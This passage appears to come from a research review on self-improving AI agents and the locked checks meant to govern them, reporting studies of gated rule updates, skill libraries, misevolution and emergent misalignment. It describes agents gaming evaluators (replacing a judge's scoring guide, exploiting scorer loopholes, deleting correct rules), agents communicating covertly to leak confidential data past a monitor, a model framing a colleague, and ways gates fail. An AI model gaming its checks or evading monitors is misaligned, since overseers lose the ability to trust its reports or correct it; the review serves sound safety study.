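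Ouroboros has looser restrictions, which its owner sets by choosing a mode. In one mode the agent can't edit its program. In another it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern it, and in a third it can edit those too if the change passes review. A program takes a digital fingerprint of each proposed change, several AI models review the change, and the program then confirms that the fingerprint still matches. The supervising program acts on an emergency stop before the agent sees the command. Razzhigaev and colleagues also treat the choice of model as a setting to audit, because an agent that can choose which company's model it runs on could switch to one that refuses less, without touching a governance file.

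### How much did they gain?

The robot study has the clearest gains. The agent moves and stacks small objects, and it may call its model at most 14 times per task. After some practice, a model reads the record of failures and proposes new rules and facts. The rules can't contain numbers, and every fact must cite the tool reading it came from. The gate then compares the old and new texts on 24 tasks, three times each. It admits the new text only if the agent passes at least three more attempts with it than with the old text, and makes no more unsafe attempts. An attempt is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table. Yang and Xu fixed each safety condition before the runs it was used to judge.

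They tested the agent on 33 tasks of kinds it had never practiced, again three times each. With its starting text, the agent passed 42 of 99 attempts. With the final texts from five improvement runs, it passed between 60 and 84. A run with the first version of the procedure kept no changes, and neither did two of six later runs.

The agent mostly learned to use its 14 calls better. All 57 failures with the starting text came from running out of calls, and the strongest learned texts included an instruction to put a whole pick-and-place movement into one call. With 20 calls, the agent passed 68 attempts with the starting text and 83 to 89 with three of the learned texts, so a smaller advantage remained. What the agent learned also seems specific to the model, since a different model passed 21 attempts with the starting text and 13 with one of the learned texts.

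Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite the instructions it used to propose changes. In the first attempt, the rewritten instructions filled up with tips for this robot, and the gate accepted none of them. The researchers then added a rule that the instructions must apply to any robot, and in the next attempt the gate accepted one rewrite. Three fresh runs with the new instructions produced texts that passed 229 of 297 attempts, compared with 166 for three runs with the old instructions. Much of the gap comes from two runs with the old instructions that kept the starting text. With only three runs on each side, a gap this large could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence of recursive improvement under a lock.

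The Infinity Machine achieved more impressive results without improving itself. Over six days in October 2026, its agents beat the best published results on four open problems in quantum information. They also redesigned a chip component so that each basic operation used 78% less energy in simulation. In every case, the agents used the system's original prompts and tools to improve a solution.

The system did propose one change to itself, consisting of four pieces of advice drawn from notes on earlier runs, such as not repeating a search that had already been tried. With this advice, its score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and its score on a held-out set stayed at 1.000. But the changed system cost 2.02 times as much to run, and the gate rejected the change because it allows at most 1.5 times. Ganesan notes that the gain is small enough to be noise and concludes that there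 is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

Ouroboros has changed itself far more often. Its longest-running public copy, Hope, made 1,085 changes to its own program in 161 days. For example, when users pointed out that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check. Repairs like this are useful, but Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report testing Hope's abilities before and after the changes.

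Ouroboros's benchmark scores come from separate, frozen versions with self-modification switched off. One version scored 87% on a set of difficult command-line tasks, three points above the best earlier result, though that result used a different model. Ouroboros did about as well as human-designed agents using the same model. It solved 58.2% of a set of software tasks, compared with 59.4% for OpenAI's Codex. These scores show that Ouroboros is a capable agent, but not how much of its ability came from rewriting itself.

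SAHOO is a weaker case of self-improvement than it appears from its scores. A small model, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Its average quality score rose 18.3% on code (from 0.672 to 0.795) and 16.8% on mathematical reasoning (from 0.689 to 0.805). It rose only 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness, where the model broke the constraints 170 times, mostly by making things up. The model's weights never changed, and nothing it learned on one task carried over to the next. The feedback also drew on a reference solution, which an agent in real use wouldn't normally have.

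The system stops revising when the answer has moved too far from the first one. Sahoo and colleagues measure this with a weighted average of four differences:

$$\text{drift} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

Each difference is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.44. "Distribution" compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. The ratio of quality to drift started near 1 and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, so later gains came with more drift. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as a growing loss of alignment with each gain. Some of the drift may be harmless, though, because correcting a wrong answer has to change its meaning. Their paper also reports the share of tasks on which the process stabilized as both 27.5% and 91.5%, which is a reason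 for caution about its other figures.

Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion as the robot study. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a legal agent revised its harness under a fixed panel of evaluators, and its accuracy on ten hard tasks rose from 45.3% to 55.8%. However, the gate kept only the best version so far, so the recorded score couldn't fall and luck alone would have raised it somewhat. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite permission-checking programs to reduce their running costs. Under each of two safeguards, the final programs were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run, excluding testing costs. One safeguard tested every version in full, and the other fell back on an earlier version that still passed the current tests.

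### What got past the locked checks?

None of the Infinity Machine's agents is known to have read a hidden test or escaped a sandbox, although Ganesan did not search the records systematically for attempts. The agents still found a weakness in a scorer four times, usually within a single iteration, and raised their scores without making the progress it was meant to measure. In two cases, the agents mentioned the weakness in their own reports before Ganesan saw it in the scores.

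The hidden tests did not always help. Ganesan admits that they were "only as good as the verifiers the operator wrote", and that two of them were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. For problems with an exact checker, the hidden test reran the same program, so it had the same loopholes.

In the robot study, the robot touched the table in seven held-out attempts with the learned texts and in none with the starting text. However, with the starting text it also ran out of calls more often, so it made fewer of the movements in which contact can happen. Two of the seven attempts used a text produced with the new instructions for proposing changes. Yang and Xu had decided beforehand that these texts must be no less safe than those produced with the old instructions, which led to no unsafe attempts. The new instructions failed that test, so Yang and Xu do not claim safe recursive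 improvement.

All seven contacts involved the same part of the gripper, which sits 12 millimeters below the tip when the gripper points straight down. The robot's tools report only the position of the tip, and the gate admits only facts that cite a tool reading, so the agent had no way to record where this part was. The rule that kept guesses out of the agent's instructions also excluded a fact that mattered for safety. Yang and Xu would put the missing clearance limit in the software that moves the arm, where the agent can't change it.

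### What does a lock cost?

Part of the cost comes from testing proposed changes. Testing the Infinity Machine's four pieces of advice took its gate 57 minutes and cost $8.22 in model use, about twice as much as the most expensive single run that produced a discovery. An agent that proposed dozens of small changes a day could spend more on testing them than on its work.

A gate may also reject good changes. Hope's reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempts to edit itself, but nobody has measured how many of those edits would have helped. The two later robot runs that kept no changes may have missed out on more improvement. In one, the gate rejected both candidates for unsafe attempts, and in the other it rejected the first because its gain was too small and the second because it was unsafe. Both runs ended with the starting text and its 42 passes, while the other four ended with 66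 to 84. Only accepted texts went on to the held-out tests, so nobody knows whether the rejected ones were any good.

Hiding a scorer has a cost too, because an agent can learn something about the task from reading it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, measured this with three systems that repeatedly rewrite a program. The task was to filter noise out of signals. In one setting the systems could read the scorer's code, including its fixed test cases, and in the other they couldn't. Each score is the average of three runs:

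| System | Benchmark, scorer visible | Benchmark, scorer hidden | New kinds of signal, scorer visible | New kinds of signal, scorer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.793 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | 0.803 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.741 |

Hiding the scorer lowered the benchmark score by an average of 0.093 but the score on new kinds of signal by only 0.009, so most of the apparent loss was not a loss of useful ability. The single CORAL agent did lose some useful ability, perhaps because the scorer's code had helped it understand the task. The other two systems did slightly better on new kinds of signal when the scorer was hidden.

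An agent may even do better with fewer decisions to make. Ai and colleagues compared two versions of EvoTrias with the same model and the same hidden scorer. EvoTrias averaged 0.760 on the signal task when a separate program chose which earlier attempts to build on. When the agent chose for itself, it averaged 0.639 and used more computation. These were decisions about how to search, not about safety, so the result doesn't show that a locked safety check improves performance.

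Shah and Kathrotia provide a rough comparison with and without a gate. Their starting harness solved 2 of 40 held-out software tasks. After a complete rewrite with no gate, it solved 17, and after gated changes to one module at a time, it solved 16. The gated harness used about a tenth as much text per task as the ungated one. When they gave both to a stronger model, it solved 15 tasks with the gated harness and 12 with the ungated one. The gate thus barely reduced the number of tasks solved, at least here. But the gated search also had 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the ungated search, so the gate was not the only difference.

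Some limits on improvement come from locking more than safety requires. The Infinity Machine gives each agent a named strategy, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", from a list in the kernel. The strategies worked badly on several mathematics and machine learning problems, and the system could not replace them. Ganesan wrote new ones by hand, and the next sessions produced one of the four quantum results and a better language model. A fault in the kernel also kept the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until it was repaired. Keeping the scores trustworthy did not require locking either the strategies or the memory. Ganesan now plans to let the system propose its own strategies through the gate.

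### How can people change the locked part?

Even when an agent can't change its governing layer, the people who run it can still be allowed to, and in practice they have needed to. Ganesan rewrote the scorer for a planet search four times, twice to close loopholes that agents had exploited. If nobody could have changed the scorer, the agents could have kept exploiting them.

Agents can take part in these changes without controlling them. In the Infinity Machine's ordinary mode, an agent may propose a new evaluator, but the evaluator stays inactive until a person approves it. The system also sets aside any change to itself that raises the score by more than 0.3, because a jump that large could mean a broken test. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a business agent. An optimizer can revise instructions but needs outside authority to apply its revisions.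 The published comparison never ran the optimizer, so it tests the approval process but not whether the system improves.

The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which three automatic checks replace the person. The kernel tries the new evaluator on cases with known answers, another agent tries to fool the evaluator, and a third agent, which never sees it, checks the final result. In the first of three trials, the second check caught a mistake that could have led the system to announce an old result as a discovery. The agent that set up the task had taken 215 as the record to beat, when the public record was already 223.

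In another trial, all three checks missed a simpler error. The task was to sort 31 numbers with as few fixed comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. An agent had set up the scoring backwards, so the record scored 0.455 and a better solution with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364. The checks confirmed that the evaluator accepted valid solutions, but not that it gave better ones higher scores. No agent found a solution with 179, so the error did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake on the chip task, but noticed it and cancelled the run before any agent started.

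Ouroboros gives its agent the most say over its own governance. In its most permissive mode, the agent can edit protected files if the reviewing models agree, so the governance files are harder to change than other files but not locked. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. The agent's written principles forbid it to delete the most basic of them, and the stop command and spending limit remain outside its control.

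Yang and Xu took a simpler approach and changed their rules only between runs. They recorded the rule about robot-specific instructions before the attempt it applied to, so they couldn't choose it to suit the result. However, they had revised earlier versions of the procedure after seeing some held-out scores, so those tests were no longer entirely new to them. People must also recalibrate SAHOO's limits for each new kind of task or model.

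### The missing comparison

These results are strong evidence that an agent can improve without controlling its own evaluator, but much weaker evidence of how far it can improve. The developers ran nearly all of these tests themselves, on narrow tasks and usually over a few rounds. The robot agent made most of its gains with the first or second change that the gate accepted, then leveled off. Hope has run for much longer, but without a controlled measure of its progress. A lock that has little effect in the first few rounds might limit an agent more later, once the easy improvements are gone.

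No one has compared the same self-improving agent with and without a locked governing layer. Ai and colleagues come closest, but they varied whether a system could read the scorer, not whether it could change it, and their systems improved programs instead of themselves. Yang and Xu tested a version of their robot agent that kept every new set of lessons, and it fell to 24 passes, well below the starting text's score. That version lacked the gate and several other parts of their method. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a system without their safeguards would drift more, but they didn't test one.

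For the calendar agent, a proper test would use two copies with the same model, tasks and budget, only one of which could rewrite its tests and merge rule. A third party would score both on bug reports that neither had seen, because the unlocked copy's own score might mean very little. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model audit published runs of systems that rewrite their own code. It flagged possible integrity problems in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 74% of the hyperagents'.

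Suppose the unlocked copy reported 95% and scored 60% on the new bug reports, while the locked copy reported 72% and scored 70%. The lock would then have improved both the agent and the accuracy of its reported score. If the unlocked copy instead scored 85% on the new reports, the lock would have lowered performance by 15 points, and the owners would have to decide whether the protection was worth it. The experimenters would need several runs of each copy, since identical robot runs ended anywhere from no gain to nearly double the starting score. They would also need to keep the unlocked copy in a sandbox it could not change, so part of the governing layer would stay locked even in this experiment.

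## What can go wrong while the governing layer stays intact?

A calendar agent could grow more capable for a year without changing its tests, merge rule or halt mechanism and still become less safe. A lock keeps the agent from altering the tests and merge rule, but safety also depends on every change going through them, and on their checking the right property and judging it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail while the governance files stay the same.

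### Skills that repeat an earlier harm

A saved skill can carry harm from one task to later ones, though few people would count a folder of skills as part of an agent's governance. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a script that copies a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as a skill for the team's standard setup. Weeks later, someone else asks for the standard setup on a new project. The agent follows the saved skill and leaks that project's settings too, although the second request was harmless and an agent without the skill would have handled it safely.

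In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 525 tasks, split into 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, three blocks of malicious tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent can revise its skills after every block. After the last block, it attempts three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any harm that carried over had to come through a skill.

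The study tested four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the same model. Each agent used five methods of learning skills, and one also had a method of its own, which made 21 combinations. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded an unsafe skill in a new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15 (14 according to a second judge model). They caused harm in 25 to 31% of the new-session tasks with a method called EvoSkill, and in none with another called SkillOpt.

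Unsafe skills were often useful as well. In 12 of the 15 combinations that carried harm over, the agent completed more of its harmless work in the new session than it did without any skills. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that an update's success shows it is useful but does not give permission to reuse it more widely.

Half of the practice tasks in these episodes were malicious, a much higher share than most agents would meet. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. However, even a few malicious tasks may raise the rate considerably. In a smaller test of two combinations, it rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The exact rates are doubtful because the 16.0% starting figure is far above the 1.5%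 average, but most of the rise came from the first three tasks.

The obvious reply is to put skills behind a gate too. Mao and colleagues built one, called SafeEvolve. When the agent drafts a skill, a critic model rates its risk and marks any unsafe passages. A second model can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. Later, the system prefers skills that are useful and low in risk, and it retires those that keep leading to harm. The researchers tested SafeEvolve on one agent, OpenClaw, with two of the learning methods, and compared it with several alternatives:

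| Protection | Tasks in the new session that led to harm | Harmless work completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which tries to keep useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent's completion of harmless work also fell by 12.7 percentage points. SafeEvolve-UP avoided most of that loss. Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so the last three rows differ by only one or two harmful tasks, and the older rule-based tool did about as well with no loss of useful work. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage was that the agent loaded unsafe skills in only 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. SafeEvolve did little about the original harm, since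 OpenClaw still completed 66.0% of the malicious practice tasks, down from 70.4%.

### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also become less safe through ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent fix real software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. None of the tasks were malicious, and the agent's weights didn't change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this practice and 54.4% afterward, when it could use its saved strategies.

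In another experiment, researchers ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved well until the test at round 60, when its conduct suddenly got worse. Its records showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the records make the cause fairly clear.

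Even a sensible change to how an agent works can have this effect. An automatic search for a better way to organize a coding agent's steps produced a procedure that makes three attempts and chooses the best. A reviewer would have had little reason to reject this procedure, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% under it. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favored detailed answers, and a working harmful program is more detailed than a harmless imitation of one.

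Mao and colleagues found that harmless practice led to very little harm, but their final tasks were harmless requests, whereas Shao and colleagues asked the coding agent for something harmful. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Harmless practice may make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making it much more likely to cause harm unprompted.

Gong and colleagues cite a study in which repeated feedback on their tasks led agents working together, with fixed weights, to develop covert ways to communicate. The agents leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and a monitor that checked their messages.

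People who favor a locked governing layer can reply that these failures call for a gate that checks more. A gate that repeated the harmful requests after every round of practice would have detected the fall in refusals from 99.4%. But someone has to think of each test first, and a test for harmful code would not have revealed that the customer-service agent was giving refunds too freely. Some changes also bypass the gate, as EvoAgent's long-term memory does.

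### Training that changes learned values

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had written their own programming problems and trained on them. The models became less safe even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. In longer runs, the decline was gradual.

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior in areas the training never touched, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and it began saying it was willing to harm people when it answered unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the same effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They asked each model to finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure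 code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs. But both had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible, which is a bad sign for systems that are meant to become more capable. In the runs where misalignment appeared, it came late, after the models had nearly mastered their task. Stopping those runs early avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. To do this, a developer has to test the model's conduct throughout training and stop when it starts to worsen.

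Reward hacking can have a similar effect, so a flaw in a fixed evaluator may change the values encoded in a model's weights. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit flawed programming tests also became misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models often learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one evaluation, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague, and a small model did this in 65% of trials. Other runs showed little change.

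Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another open model and tested two remedies. One was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. It still learned to exploit them, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. (Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from this method in their models.) The other remedy was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented such exploits as a useful way to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, since the model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged.

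But after this model learned to exploit the tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A gate based on questioning the model before the later training would have classified it as protected.

Researchers may be able to intervene more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a group of internal activity patterns linked to misalignment and removed it throughout training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Whether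 a model passes a gate may therefore depend on the choice of judge.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The Infinity Machine's agents exploited weaknesses in tests that they couldn't change, and ordinary commercial systems have had similar problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrote instructions for AI models, mostly models that reviewed contracts.

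One of these systems was improving a judge model that rated software from 1 to 5, and a fixed program compared the ratings with those of human experts. The system replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. The experts' scores were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the change.

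In another case, a fault in importing human reviews marked some bad contracts as acceptable. When an agent correctly objected that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the evaluator counted the objection as a mistake. The system then deleted the agent's rules about tax clauses. In a third case, the system filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems.

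A wrong evaluator does more harm when it is used repeatedly to choose changes, because the system can get steadily worse. To guard against this, Wahi let simple mechanical checks, such as limits on the size of each edit and a test that the agent's output still had the right format, overrule the judge model but not the reverse. Wahi also planted test cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score would reveal cheating. In about fifty rounds, the mechanical checks rejected or reversed 13 changes.

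This is a sensible arrangement, but mechanical checks can also be wrong. A simple program recorded the 3s, and another imported the reviews incorrectly. Engineers can find such a fault and fix it once, which is much easier than correcting how a judge model scores. Wahi rewrote the judge's scoring guide four times without improving the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Agreement rose, from 42.6% to 51.9%, only when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score.

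### How small error rates add up

Even a good gate will make a serious mistake eventually if it has to judge enough dangerous proposals. Suppose it misses 1% of unsafe updates and the system proposes one unsafe update in every round. The chance that it admits at least one in 100 rounds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. After 300 rounds it is about 95%. If an unsafe update came only once in ten rounds, the chance over 100 rounds would be about 10%, so it helps a great deal to have a system that rarely proposes unsafe changes.

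The calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent. If the gate always misses one kind of unsafe update, every proposal of that kind will get through, including the first.

A stricter gate lowers the risk but also rejects more good updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a limit on this trade-off for gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from measurements that overlap:

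$$\text{share of safe updates admitted} \leq C\,\delta^{\beta}$$

Here *δ* is the share of unsafe updates that the gate admits. *C* depends on how closely safe and unsafe updates resemble each other, and *β* is between 0 and 1. As *δ* approaches zero, so does the share of safe updates that the gate admits.

For example, suppose the gate uses one score for each update, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart. A gate that admits 1% of unsafe updates can admit at most about 9% of safe ones. If people tighten it to admit only 0.01% of unsafe updates, it admits at most about 0.3% of safe ones. With a better measurement that put the centers four standard deviations apart, the same tightening would reduce the share of safe updates admitted from 95% to 61%.

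Scrivens shows that, under certain assumptions, a classifying gate with such overlap can't keep admitting improvements forever while the total risk stays bounded, if the permitted risk falls at the usual rates. A gate that admits only updates it can prove safe avoids this problem, because it never admits an unsafe update. In Scrivens's example, the gate starts from a version known to be safe, calculates how far the weights can move before the behavior could become unsafe, and admits any update within that distance. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this method admitted about 35% of safe updates, although the guarantee depended on an estimate of how quickly the model's behavior could change. It is unclear whether such proofs could cover worrying conduct in a large model, such as a willingness to deceive.

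*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests that share a single error budget, which limits the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement, provided the tests are valid. If the budget is 5%, for example, the first test might use half of it, the next a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however long the process runs. Later updates therefore need more and more evidence.

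*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a looser limit, which caps the expected share of accepted updates that make an agent unacceptably worse. In its experiments, 45.59% of the updates made the agent worse when a gate accepted any update with a higher score. The paper's method, TRUST, reduced this to 2.78% of accepted updates and led to higher final scores than other statistical gates.

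These results are good evidence that errors need not pile up, at least in performance. But "worse" in these experiments meant a lower score on questions and programming problems, and neither method measures safety unless its test does. Limiting the share of bad updates also suits faults that a later update can repair, whereas a single bad update might be too many for an agent that could destroy a hospital's records.

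### Rules that go out of date

A rule can become weaker even if no one changes it and the agent always follows it. Suppose the owners of the calendar program require a person to read every edit. A reviewer working eight hours a day can spend an hour and a half on each edit if the agent proposes five a day, but less than two and a half minutes if it proposes 200.

Safety tests can also go out of date. Gong and colleagues point out that tests designed for one updater may not cover the changes a later one proposes. A coding agent that once tried to bypass a permission check might learn to alter the program that runs the tests, and the original tests would miss this.

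Companies already have trouble keeping their tests current. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not found misalignment this severe. It then added tests that target the behavior directly, but wrote that finding the most worrying behaviors before release remains difficult.

A lock restricts the agent but not the people responsible for it, so they can still amend a rule when it stops working. Anthropic did this with its tests, and Ganesan did it by rewriting the Infinity Machine's scorers. This answers the objection if people notice the problem in time and understand it well enough to write a better rule.

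They may increasingly need AI for both. Wahi warns against letting a language model define what counts as correct, but did so for part of the software benchmark. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a model tuned to match their scores handled the other 39, because the alternative was to have no benchmark. In TRUST, a language model helps decide how much evidence each update needs. Mao and colleagues used Claude Code to write their safety tasks and other models to judge the results.

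This kind of help can give an agent indirect write access to its own rules. The calendar agent might draft a new merge rule for its owners, explain why the old one is out of date and summarize the evidence. If the owners always accept, the agent is in effect choosing the rule, even though the lock still works and the owners make the change themselves.

People can limit this dependence by getting advice from an unrelated model and checking a sample of the work themselves. Three human annotators checked 450 of Mao and colleagues' test records. One judge model agreed with the majority 93.56% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (93.78%). That is good evidence that the judge was reliable on those tasks. But this check works only while people can recognize the right answer. If an agent's changes become too complicated for its owners to assess, they can no longer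 tell whether the AI's advice is good by checking a sample.

### Can people still correct the system?

A system could also pass all its present tests and yet become harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who earlier proposed the Two-Gate rule, argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a self-modifying system must behave acceptably now and also remain "teachable". A teachable system can still absorb new information from people and apply it in new situations after any series of permitted changes.

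Suppose a system learns from both its success at tasks and people's corrections. If it changes its learning procedure so that corrections count for less, it may perform just as well on familiar work. But when a new law forbids something that used to be allowed, the same number of corrections will change its behavior less than before. It might keep breaking the law in every case except the examples people showed it.

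Wang and colleagues consider hard limits necessary and often the safest immediate defense. But they argue that limiting what a system can do now doesn't ensure that people can teach it something different later. An agent with a locked gate and halt mechanism may still be free to change how it learns.

Wang and colleagues offer slight experimental evidence, which they present as an illustration. They trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit, then trained a copy well beyond it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When they gave both the same correction, accuracy on related examples rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. The gains varied by more than 0.3 points from run to run, so the difference could easily be chance.

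Shao and colleagues provide more substantial evidence, although they weren't testing this theory. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past successes that pointed toward a bad decision. In one, a medical agent that had often received good feedback for reassuring people told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases. The rate fell to 51.4% when the researchers instructed the models to treat memories only as references, and it was zero without the memories. The coding agent's refusal rate, which had fallen to 54.4%, recovered only to 66.9% after a similar instruction.

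The instruction, an ordinary correction, had only a limited effect on what the agents had learned. Removing the memories worked much better, at least in the 40 cases. People can still correct an agent with frozen weights by deleting its memories, as long as it can't prevent them, but they lose any useful experience those memories held. Retraining is less reliable. When Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model that had trained itself, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Restoring the old weights would undo the damage but also erase everything the model had learned since.

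Developers could add correctability to the properties the gate checks. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each new version a fixed set of corrections, measuring how much its behavior changes, and rejecting any version that responds too little. If the test were accurate, the proof for a locked gate would apply to correctability too. But the test can use only corrections people have already thought of, and developers will also need the system to respond to new ones.

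People must also find everything that needs correcting. Chen and colleagues note that one successful route proves an attack works, whereas a repair must address every place where the bad influence might return. They found little research on whether developers can repair all the skills and models derived from a bad update, or whether the fault returns when the agent resumes learning.
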